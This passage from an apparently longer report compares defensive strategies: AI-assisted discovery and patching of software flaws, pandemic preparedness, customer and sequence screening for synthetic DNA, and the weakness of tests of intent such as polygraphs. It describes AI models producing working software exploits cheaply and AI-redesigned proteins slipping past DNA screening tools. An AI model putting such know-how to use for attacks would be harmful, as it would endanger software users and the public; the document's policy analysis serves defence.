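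Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in a hospital's software on day 0. The maintainer confirms it on day 7 and publishes a patch on day 21. By day 24, an attacker has studied the patch and written an attack. If the hospital takes 90 days to install the patch, it is exposed from day 24 to day 111, a total of 87 days. If the maintainer published the patch a week sooner, the hospital would still be exposed for 87 days, because the attack would also come a week sooner. Installing the patch within ten days would reduce the exposure to seven days.

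Companies can release and install security patches faster. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the software company Oracle has moved to monthly patches for critical security problems, and that Anthropic has urged organisations to test and install patches faster. Some critical services may have to let software patch itself without human approval. But an update can break a system, so a hospital, for example, has good reason to test one before installing it on the machines that store its scans.

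### What vetted defenders have found and fixed

The largest published result comes from Glasswing. Anthropic reported that between April and July 2026 its partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. According to Help Net Security, more than 33,000 of all these flaws were rated critical or high severity. Only some of the partners supplied data, so the real total is probably higher. The figures don't show how many flaws the partners fixed.

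Other projects better show the gap between finding flaws and fixing them. The security firm Trail of Bits keeps a running count for an initiative covering 70 open-source codebases. By August 2026, the initiative had reported 2,036 potential flaws, and maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23%. Some of the other reports had been closed as mistaken or unimportant, so the share of real flaws fixed was higher.

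| Project | Who counted | Flaws found | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners' systems | Anthropic, from a subset of partners | At least 129,000 | No figure |
| Linux kernel | OpenAI | 948 | 61 within ten days |
| Firefox | OpenAI, with severity rated by Mozilla | 81 of high severity | Many, possibly all |
| Initiative covering 70 open-source codebases | Trail of Bits | 2,036 potential flaws | 466 |

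By the end of OpenAI's ten-day project, developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws in the main version of the Linux kernel and were preparing patches for 43 more. OpenAI was still sending out reports, starting with the most serious flaws. For Firefox, Help Net Security reported that Mozilla had released fixes for many of the 81 flaws that GPT‑6 Cyber found, while ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reported that Mozilla had patched them, without mentioning exceptions.

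European cyber agencies have tested the models too. In November, ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects the computers of EU institutions, published a review of 27 software projects that they had carried out with several companies' models. OpenAI reports that maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws it found and confirmed 95% of those as genuine. This is good evidence that expert teams can use AI without sending maintainers large numbers of false reports, though it is weaker evidence about the possible flaws that maintainers hadn't assessed. ENISA's work with OpenAI's models also led to fixes for four flaws, including the one in Vulnerability-Lookup.

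Ranking these programmes by the number of flaws would be a mistake. OpenUK, a British organisation for open technology, points out that companies mostly report their own figures, which aren't directly comparable. One company counted 18,016 "instances" of only 886 distinct flaws, because the same flaw can appear in many customers' systems.

Most flaws also never lead to an attack. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports research by the security firm VulnCheck, where one researcher concluded that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. The 1% figure may be low partly because defenders fixed flaws before attackers could use them. But attackers also ignore most flaws that humans find, so fixing 1,000 flaws doesn't mean preventing 1,000 attacks.

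In June, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported that the number of flaws needing urgent action had stayed flat even as total disclosures rose. That may have changed by October. According to Google figures cited by ITPro, monthly disclosures had by then more than doubled since the start of the year, and the number of flaws attackers exploited was rising in a similar way.

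The clearest evidence of prevented harm comes from a much smaller case. CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed.

### Stopping a pandemic

Much of the work of defending against a pandemic has to happen before anyone knows what the pathogen will be, because the defences have to reach people and buildings, and some take years to install. A software patch, by contrast, can be copied to a million computers at almost no cost.

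Early detection is difficult because most tests look for particular known pathogens. Esvelt recommends sequencing all the genetic material in samples such as sewage and looking for any sequence that becomes exponentially more common. This could reveal a virus nobody thought to test for, including one that spreads for a long time before people fall ill. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak nine days sooner means finding it when it is one-eighth the size. Finding a small outbreak requires a lot of sequencing, because the samples contain only a few fragments of the virus among an enormous amount of harmless material.

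Vaccines are likely to come later. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and mass vaccination with fully tested vaccines began in Britain that December. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a target of developing a vaccine against a new threat within 100 days. If infections doubled every three days, they would double 33 times in that period, turning one infection into more than eight billion. A real outbreak would slow down well before then, as people stayed at home or became immune, but a vaccine alone could still arrive too late.

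Protective equipment can work from the first day if people already have it. Esvelt gives priority to the workers who supply food, water, power, health care and policing, because a society can survive a long lockdown if these services continue. He wants them to have reusable respirators that reliably block infection and are comfortable enough to wear for a whole shift. An ordinary stockpile of disposable masks might run out within weeks.

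Cleaner indoor air requires less effort from the people it protects. If infected people breathe out virus at a steady rate in a room where the air mixes well, the concentration levels off at a value inversely proportional to the rate at which the room removes the virus. Raising the removal rate from two air changes an hour to eight therefore cuts the concentration by three-quarters. Better ventilation, filters and *far-UVC* lamps can all do this. The lamps use a wavelength of ultraviolet light that kills germs but penetrates human skin much less than ordinary germicidal light, though researchers are still studying their long-term safety. Clean air does less for two people talking face to face, because one can breathe in the other's virus before the room removes it.

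Several imperfect measures can together stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If respirators halve transmission, that number falls to 1.5 and the outbreak still grows. If cleaner air halves it again, to 0.75, each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. As with screening and monitoring, this calculation assumes that the measures work independently. If people took off their respirators because they trusted the air, the combined effect would be smaller.

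### When attack stays cheaper

Some attacks may remain easier than any defence. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as closing when protection becomes reasonably affordable, and suggests that for nuclear explosions this may never happen. If destruction stays easier than protection however far technology advances, developing protective technologies first can delay a catastrophe but can't remove the danger. An attacker could also release several viruses at once or choose one that existing vaccines don't stop. Respirators and clean air would still help against anything that spreads through the air.

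Software attacks are becoming very cheap. OpenAI's Linux search cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 for each flaw with a working attack. Hacking competitions have historically paid at least $20,000 for a working attack. OpenAI also searched a hardened kernel that exposed less code to attackers, and obtained 21 working attacks for $32,936, about $1,570 each. The two searches differed in size and set-up, so the comparison is rough, but the hardening doesn't seem to have made each attack much more expensive.

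Defenders can run the same search for flaws as attackers, often with the advantage of having the source code before release. One patch also removes a flaw for every attacker. If flaws were limited in number and defenders could find nearly all of them, attackers would eventually run out of flaws to exploit.

Mozilla used Anthropic's models to find and fix 271 bugs for a single Firefox release earlier in 2026, yet GPT‑6 Cyber later found 81 more of high severity. A defender who has fixed everything the current model can find may still be vulnerable to flaws that the next one finds. Preventing whole categories of flaws, for example by rewriting code in a programming language that rules out common memory errors, may therefore give longer-lasting protection than finding them one at a time. *Sandboxes*, which isolate programs from the rest of a computer, can also limit the damage from flaws that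 nobody has found.

In November, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". This is encouraging, but it concerns only one project, which is exceptionally well supported.

Uneven protection is a more immediate problem. If 90% of hospitals install a patch, attackers can often scan the internet for the remaining 10% instead of choosing targets at random. The patch reduces the number of possible victims but doesn't stop an attacker from finding one. The unpatched organisations are likely to be smaller ones, which may find it harder to patch quickly. In ENISA's survey, 43% of the IT service providers had not carried out any cybersecurity assessments in a year.

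COVID-19 vaccines were also distributed unevenly. By early 2022, most people in rich countries had received at least two doses, while only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received any. The virus could keep spreading among unprotected people and produce new variants that reached everyone else. A defence that works well in wealthy countries may therefore not be enough to end a pandemic.

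### Why defenders need early access

If everyone receives a powerful cyber model on the same day, attackers have an advantage. An attacker can use the first suitable flaw immediately, while defenders have to verify flaws, write patches and get them installed. Defenders therefore need the model first, and somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. So, at least in software, the case for building defences depends partly on screening users.

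Overly strict screening also delays defence. Clubic reports that ENISA spent months asking OpenAI for access before receiving it in July 2026. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower tier, leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If those attackers already have comparable capabilities, turning away a legitimate defender makes the world less safe.

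Companies can reduce this problem by giving defenders the results of a model's work instead of the model. Anthropic lets business customers scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested patches, and a person must approve the patches. The customer can't ask the Mythos model running the scan to write an attack. Anthropic has also promised $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. The credits help projects that couldn't manage a model with fewer safeguards themselves.

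Even a list of flaws is dangerous if an attacker has it, so the provider still has to know whether the customer is responsible for the code. That is especially hard to verify for open-source software, since anyone can download a copy. Red teams that need to test a working attack will still need more direct access.

Biology is different because many defences against pathogens don't require access to anything dangerous. An engineer can design a better respirator or install air filters without knowing how to alter a virus, and a city can sequence its sewage to detect outbreaks without supplying anyone with a pathogen. Vaccine researchers do sometimes need restricted information, such as which parts of a virus antibodies recognise. But governments can start on the other defences before deciding which scientists to trust with such information.

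## Synthetic DNA: checking the customer and checking the order

Improving the air in public buildings and stockpiling good respirators will take years. Meanwhile, anyone who wants to build a dangerous virus from scratch needs DNA, and the companies that make DNA to order can refuse to sell it. These suppliers can check both who is buying and what they have ordered, which makes DNA sales a close comparison for vetted access to AI models. One difference is that a supplier can hold an order for days while it investigates, whereas an AI model answers within seconds.

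### What synthesis companies sell

DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, which come in four kinds, written A, C, G and T. A researcher sends a supplier a sequence of these letters and receives the matching molecules by post. Sequences range from a few dozen letters to whole genes of thousands. Most orders come from drug companies, universities and contract laboratories, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Many suppliers also make RNA, a related molecule, and the rules cover both as "nucleic acids".

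A virus's genes are the instructions for making more of it. Someone with the right laboratory skills could therefore make a pathogen from synthetic DNA without a live sample, as Acelas, Pálya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*. Locked freezers and background checks on laboratory staff don't prevent this, because nothing has to leave a pathogen laboratory. But honest researchers often need genes from dangerous pathogens, for instance to develop a vaccine. Suppliers call such genes, and other stretches of DNA that could help someone make a dangerous agent, *sequences of concern*.

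Researchers synthesised poliovirus in 2002, showing that the danger was real, and companies then began working on ways to prevent misuse, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey's *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that did not properly vet the purchase. Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure to check orders and customers, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

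### One order, step by step

Suppose a researcher at a new vaccine company orders the gene for a surface protein of a dangerous virus. The supplier uses the forms and guidance from IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit that supports DNA screening. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) explains the forms and guidance.

The supplier screens every new customer in the same way. When the researcher opens an account, the supplier asks for a name, email address, phone number, shipping address, employer and website. It looks for the name on government watchlists, checks that the email address works and belongs to the employer, and finds the shipping address on a map.

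Software then compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Under the US rules of 2024, suppliers had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides in an order. A matching sequence may be harmless, because harmful bacteria share many ordinary genes with their harmless relatives. Suppliers could therefore exempt matching sequences with no known harmful effect, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Some tools also rank the matches, such as UltraSEQ, from the research organisation Battelle, which has five levels of concern.

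In this case the software flags the gene, and the supplier puts the order on hold while it verifies the researcher's identity more carefully, using a video call, a government ID or a commercial identity service. The supplier also looks for evidence that the researcher does this kind of work, such as publications, a grant or a licence to handle regulated pathogens. The evidence should be recent and relevant to the gene. Someone who has only published on crop diseases would have to explain why they need a human virus.

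The supplier also asks what the gene is for. At a large university, a biosafety officer, who oversees biological risks, can sign the form to confirm that the institution has approved the work, so the supplier doesn't have to assess the project. A new company may have no such officer, so the supplier looks for at least two other signs that the company is genuine, such as registration as a legal entity and official approval to work with biological materials.

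Finally, the supplier ships the gene, asks for more evidence or refuses. If it can't resolve its doubts, it should report the order to the authorities. It also keeps a record so that investigators can trace the DNA if something goes wrong. The newest US policy requires suppliers to keep these records for at least eight years.

A DNA supplier can therefore approve the vaccine company for one gene and investigate again when the company orders a different one. This approach is closer to the separate credentials that Wybitul proposes for each kind of knowledge than to the broad tiers that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

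### What each check misses

The sequence check can't tell a vaccine laboratory from a malicious buyer, because both may order the same gene. It can also miss a hazard that doesn't resemble anything in the database.

The customer check doesn't fill the second gap. A biosafety officer's signature shows that an institution has approved a project, but the supplier usually asks for one only after the software flags something. If a hazardous sequence isn't on any list, even a suspicious customer may face only the basic identity check.

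The supplier also cannot detect a trusted buyer's hidden purpose. An employee of a real vaccine company could have a grant, a publication record and a signed form, and still plan to misuse the gene. Customers' descriptions of their plans are often no help, and suppliers told Carter and colleagues that many simply write "research purposes". Longer descriptions are hard to judge too, because an expert on one pathogen may know little about the others. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a PhD in biomedical engineering tried to assess orders involving several different organisms and came away with more respect for the people who do it.

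Some honest researchers look suspicious. Scientists in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses even when they work at well-known universities, and some respected laboratories have no formal approval process for a supplier to rely on. Watchlists can also flag the wrong person, since many people share a name and a name can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet.

Sometimes the supplier doesn't know who will use the DNA. A reseller may collect orders in one country and send them to a manufacturer in another. The reseller can check the user more easily, but the manufacturer may not know it is dealing with a reseller unless the reseller says so.

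The two checks also combine differently from screening and monitoring in the earlier formula, where the miss rates multiplied because a harmful user had to get past both barriers. A DNA supplier refuses an order only if the software flags it *and* the customer fails the investigation, so an attacker succeeds if either check fails. Suppose the software misses 5% of dangerous orders, and staff wrongly approve 10% of the malicious customers they investigate. The supplier would then fill 14.5% of malicious customers' dangerous orders, 5% because the software missed them and 9.5% because staff approved them after a flag.

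Investigating every customer fully would reduce the miss rate from 14.5% to 10%, but most of the work would involve people buying harmless DNA. Refusing every flagged order would reduce it to 5%, but vaccine laboratories would no longer get the genes they need. The present system has a higher miss rate, but it keeps DNA cheap and easy for most customers to buy. Cheaper investigations would make that compromise less necessary. Carter and colleagues report that Acelas and colleagues found that leading AI models with access to publication and sanctions databases could verify customers as accurately as human experts, at about a tenth of the cost.

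### Testing the software and the suppliers

Screening software does well on sequences that experts already agree are dangerous. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers an unlabelled set of dangerous and harmless sequences. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) report in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* that every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous ones and classified at least 97% of all the sequences correctly. Many of the disagreements came from different definitions of a sequence of concern. These results are good evidence that suppliers can buy software that works on known threats, but they don't show that suppliers use it or investigate what it flags.

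A test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), first reported in 2024, was much less encouraging. The researchers tested whether 38 suppliers would stop a customer with no evident need from acquiring genetic material related to the 1918 influenza virus and the toxin ricin. Dozens shipped material, according to the *Nature Communications* paper that Fleetwood quotes in *'Critical Loophole' in U.S. Biosecurity Rules*. The laboratory part of the study used harmless DNA.

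The material the suppliers shipped was legal, though reports of this test sometimes say it was regulated. The researchers wanted to show both that suppliers were careless and that the law was too narrow. They argued that companies had little reason to verify a customer when a competitor might fill the order without asking. They proposed extending the regulations and requiring regular tests of suppliers, similar to the simulated attacks that companies use to test their computer security.

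The test is strong evidence that many suppliers were not a serious obstacle. It is weaker evidence of how easily someone could cause a pandemic, because making a virus still takes considerable skill. The researchers wrote of what a "skilled individual" could do.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) examined a newer weakness. Biologists use AI to design proteins that do the same job as a natural one but have a different sequence. The team, led by researchers at Microsoft, tested whether screening software would recognise dangerous proteins redesigned this way. Some tools missed many of them. The researchers told the developers before publishing, and the developers improved their software. Afterwards the tools caught, on average, about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

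The remaining 3% matters because AI can produce a very large number of designs. But the study only predicted by computer which designs were likely to work, and did not make the proteins. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that researchers have so far validated only some AI-designed proteins of this kind in the laboratory, so it is unclear how many of the others would work. Researchers who want the sensitive data from Wittmann and colleagues' study have to apply to IBBIS, which checks who they are and why they need it.

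Microsoft researchers continued the collaboration in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), which they wrote with staff from two synthesis companies and several developers of screening software. The people who can fix the weaknesses are therefore helping to look for them.

A longer-term response is to screen for what a sequence does instead of what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case, and then moving to more complicated features of pathogens. The number of possible proteins is enormous, but physics and chemistry greatly limit which ones can work, and software may be able to learn those limits. The approach still needs much research.

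Even strong supporters of DNA screening are now less sure how long it will work. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that advances in AI and DNA assembly have forced them to change their strategy. They still expect better screening to help a great deal, but would give it lower priority if it stopped being effective. They also plan to work on other suppliers, such as contract laboratories and companies that sell live pathogens.

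### The rules in late 2026

In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed the framework. The first stage was due to begin on 26 April 2025, and a stricter second stage on 13 October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The second stage would have required suppliers to check stretches as short as 50 nucleotides, down from 200, and to look for harmful sequences that didn't come from a listed pathogen.

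Nine days after the first stage was due, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took far longer. On 2 October 2026, less than two weeks before the second stage, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the guidance that suppliers needed to apply the new standard had still not appeared.

The replacement came on 5 November, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it works. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy DNA, RNA and the machines that make them only from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must verify its customers and check every order of at least 50 nucleotides with NIST-approved software. The software must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Under the old framework,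 suppliers largely vouched for themselves, but NIST will now test the software and the suppliers.

Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One person's violation can also count against their institution, so universities have a strong reason to control how their staff buy DNA. The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

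Most of the other rules are voluntary or still proposals:

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Issued in November 2026, with full effect from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Pending in Congress | Nobody yet |
| UK screening guidance | Published in October 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary |
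| EU Biotech Act | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet |
| ISO 20688-2 | International standard, published in 2024 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
| IGSC protocol | In use, updated in 2024 | Consortium members, by agreement |

Four documents from 2024, the US framework, the UK guidance, the IGSC protocol and ISO 20688-2, call for suppliers to verify every customer's identity, and to check the customer's legitimacy and intended use when an order contains a sequence of concern. They differ on the details. For example, only the UK guidance and the IGSC protocol mention government-issued ID for those orders.

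The EU proposal would go further than current US policy by covering every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. New Zealand is also considering mandatory screening, but its bill has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national rules, although major Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the IGSC.

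The biggest gap in the American policy is that it doesn't oblige laboratories to use certified suppliers for research without federal funding, which makes up around a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Trump's 2025 order had also called for legislative proposals within 180 days to cover private buyers. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged the Office of Science and Technology Policy to approach Congress sooner about a law that would clearly authorise the government to regulate DNA synthesis.

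The two bills in Congress would close this gap. S. 3741, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar proposed in January 2026, would have the Department of Commerce require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). H.R. 10197 has been with a House committee since August, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in January 2027. NTI wants the next Congress to combine them.

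Many suppliers want a binding law. Gammack, who wrote *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, is an executive at a synthesis company that screens its orders. Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a competitor that skips it can win the business. A law covering the whole American market would also affect suppliers elsewhere, because American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders.

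The existing policy has practical problems too. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, says that the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part. Esvelt, who proposed the "delay, detect, defend" plan for pandemics, also welcomed the policy but thought the 50-nucleotide minimum still left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that DNA synthesis isn't the only way to make a dangerous pathogen, and she also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

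It is uncertain how many suppliers comply. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Carter and colleagues think the standards for customer checks are still too vague for anybody to certify that a supplier meets them. The new American policy requires certification anyway, so officials will have to settle questions such as whether a supplier may ever ship to a private house.

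Even if the 80% target were met, one supplier in five would still not screen orders. Someone who approached five suppliers at random would have a 67% chance of reaching at least one of these. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep it unclear which suppliers might let an order through, but this is less useful if a buyer can try several. Reporting helps more, because on average four of the five suppliers would check the order, and any of them could alert the authorities.

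### Benchtop synthesisers

A laboratory can also buy a *benchtop synthesiser* and make DNA on its own premises. A DNA supplier sees every sequence a customer orders, but the manufacturer of a synthesiser may see only the sale. It can investigate the buyer once, before the buyer has decided what to make. After that, the owner controls who uses the machine, and the users may include new staff, visiting students or whoever buys it second-hand. Egan and Heim noted a similar difference between renting out computing power and selling chips.

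One solution is to put the sequence check inside the machine. The 2024 framework recommended that manufacturers build in screening with regularly updated databases, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Under the stricter November policy, a new machine must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, and can work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has verified. This resembles Drexler's limited assembler, which would make only approved products.

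When built-in screening flags a job, somebody still has to decide whether to allow it. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to make a gene that the software would normally block. SecureDNA, a free screening system, lets an institution's biosafety officer approve exceptions. The machine can then check the requested sequence, but its owner has to judge whether the person requesting it should make it. A careful university may do this better than a distant supplier, since its biosafety officer can visit the laboratory and talk to the researcher, but a negligent or malicious owner could approve almost anything.

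Companies may also hesitate to send confidential designs to an outside screening service. SecureDNA checks sequences without revealing them, and it works on benchtop machines. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026) argue in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* that free, private screening could make governments more willing to regulate, because regulation would no longer put their own companies at a disadvantage. They think screening could keep pandemic pathogens out of most people's reach for many years, though AI protein design will gradually weaken this protection.

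The machines that laboratories already own are harder to deal with. Gronvall noted that the new policy covers only newly made machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or accept them in part exchange, but doesn't require this. It also doesn't cover privately funded buyers, whether they are buying a machine or ordering DNA by post. Monrad and colleagues think securing benchtop machines is essential to their 2030 goals, yet as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full-time.

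## Can good intentions be verified before access is granted?

DNA suppliers and AI companies can check an applicant's passport or employer, but they have no direct test of intent. Suppose they had one that caught 90% of people who meant harm and cleared 99% of those who didn't. Suppose also that a million people applied for access to a dangerous technology, and ten of them meant harm.

On average, the test flags nine of the ten harmful applicants and passes one. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990 applicants, which is about 10,000 harmless people. Only about one flagged person in 1,100 is harmful, because there are about 100,000 times as many harmless applicants as harmful ones. For half of the flagged people to be harmful, the test would have to clear about 99.999% of harmless applicants instead of 99%.

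The harm from wrongly flagging an honest applicant depends on what the provider does next, as with a classifier's false alarms. Refusing 1% of honest applicants could be justified if it cut the number of harmful users from ten to one.

The harmful applicants who pass are a bigger problem if just one of them could cause a catastrophe. If ten harmful people apply and the test has a 10% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the test would have to catch about 99.9% of harmful applicants.

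### Spies and lie detectors

The polygraph, or lie detector, is the best-known attempt at such a test. An examiner asks questions while the machine records physical responses such as heart rate, then infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for using polygraphs to screen US government staff.

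The review's main example has 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes an *accuracy index* of 0.90, which means that if an examiner compared a random liar's chart with a random truthful person's, the liar's would look more deceptive 90% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50. An agency can make the polygraph stricter or more lenient:

- If it wants to catch most spies, eight of the ten fail, but so do 1,598 loyal employees.
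- If it wants to spare loyal employees, only 39 of them fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

The lenient setting gives the right answer for more than 99.5% of employees, but trusting everyone without testing would be right for 99.9% of them, so overall accuracy is a very poor guide here. The example also assumes one spy per 1,000 employees, 100 times the rate in the invented case of a million applicants.

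Real polygraphs are probably less accurate than the example assumes. The median accuracy index in laboratory data was 0.86, and the National Research Council thought even these results were too favourable. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes in which the volunteers knew exactly what they were lying about. Screening questions are vaguer, so somebody who once mentioned a work matter to his wife may not know whether he has "revealed classified information". Screening job applicants is harder still, because the examiner has to use their past behaviour to predict what they will do.

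Honest people can also look deceptive, for instance because they are anxious about the test or belong to a group that others often distrust. Liars can learn *countermeasures*, physical or mental tricks that change their responses. These seem to work in some laboratory conditions, and a spy has much more reason to learn them than a loyal clerk.

The council advised agencies, if they used polygraphs at all, to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, and no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that wrong results were harming 400,000 workers a year before Congress banned most private employers, but not government agencies, from using polygraphs.

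Congress told the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, to revise its polygraph programme in light of the council's findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expanding the programme and ending polygraph screening as options.

### Predicting violence

Psychologists have been more successful at predicting violence, but mostly among people who are already likely to be violent. *Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour* (2012), by Seena Fazel of Oxford University and colleagues, combined 73 samples, with 24,827 people from 13 countries. Assessors had rated each person's risk using standard checklists of factors such as past offences and drug use. Over an average of about four years, 24% of the people offended.

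The checklists for violence rated 92% of the people who became violent as moderate or high risk, but they rated only 36% of those who did not become violent as low risk. In the typical sample, 41% of the people rated moderate or high risk went on to commit a violent offence, and 91% of those rated low risk did not.

These results can help a hospital decide whom to discharge, but they are nearly useless for finding a rare attacker, because a flag multiplies the odds of violence by only 0.92/0.64, or about 1.4. If one applicant in 100,000 is dangerous, then about 1.4 in 100,000 flagged applicants are dangerous.

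*A Critical Review of Research Methods* (Pistone, 2012) suggests that also assessing personality traits could improve predictions. Progress since then is hard to judge. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023), a review of studies of people discharged from secure hospitals, began by noting that the extent and quality of the evidence were still uncertain. According to *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications*, most research on these checklists concerns offenders and forensic patients. Most people who apply to use an AI model or buy DNA are neither.

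Checklists for extremism have less evidence behind them. One of the best known is TRAP-18, a list of 18 warning signs that includes fixation on a cause, a personal grievance and a thwarted career. Reid Meloy and Paul Gill applied it in 2016 to 111 terrorists who had acted alone, and found that 70% showed at least half of the signs. But everyone in the study was a terrorist, so it can't show how many harmless people have the same grievances and disappointments. In 2019 Challacombe and Lucas compared violent and non-violent cases involving "sovereign citizens", Americans who reject the government's authority. The checklist helped to distinguish the two groups, but about half of the cases were violent, and the researchers were looking back at events whose outcome was already known.

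Even people convicted of terrorism rarely return to it. Thomas Renard found in 2020 that fewer than 5% of convicted jihadists in Belgium had done so.

Applying each test's error rates to the same million applicants, ten of them harmful, gives a rough comparison:

| Test | Harmful applicants flagged | Harmless applicants flagged | Harmful applicants passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented test | 9 | 10,000 | 1 |
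| Polygraph, set to catch most spies | 8 | 160,000 | 2 |
| Polygraph, set to spare loyal staff | 2 | 3,900 | 8 |
| Violence checklists | 9 | 640,000 | 1 |

The comparison assumes that the real tests would work as well on ordinary applicants, which nobody has shown. Even under this favourable assumption, a provider using the violence checklists would turn away almost two-thirds of its honest applicants.

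### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

Even a perfect test of someone's intentions would show only what they were on the day of the test. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked since 1980 at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

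The FBI believed that Ivins feared for the future of his work on anthrax vaccines and hoped an attack would revive interest in it. If so, he formed the intention about twenty years after the Army hired him in 1980, so nobody could have detected it then.

Most known *insiders*, people who misuse legitimate access, seem to have decided to do so after they were hired. A 2013 study of more than 120 cases by Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government security body, found that the person had joined the organisation to do harm in only 6% of them. The true share may be higher, since people who plan harm from the start may be better at avoiding discovery. Still, the study fits Ćirković's argument that experience can radicalise previously harmless people.

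Ivins also hid a great deal. A federal judge allowed a panel made up mainly of psychiatrists to read his sealed medical records, and in 2011 the panel reported that his long history of psychological disturbance had begun before the Army hired him. He had been obsessed for decades with a women's student society and had broken into its houses. In 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. His colleagues mostly saw him as a harmless eccentric, an image the panel thought he had cultivated.

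The panel concluded that this history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, and that the Army could have found much of it in his medical records if it had looked. Better screening might therefore have removed him without anyone having to know his intentions.

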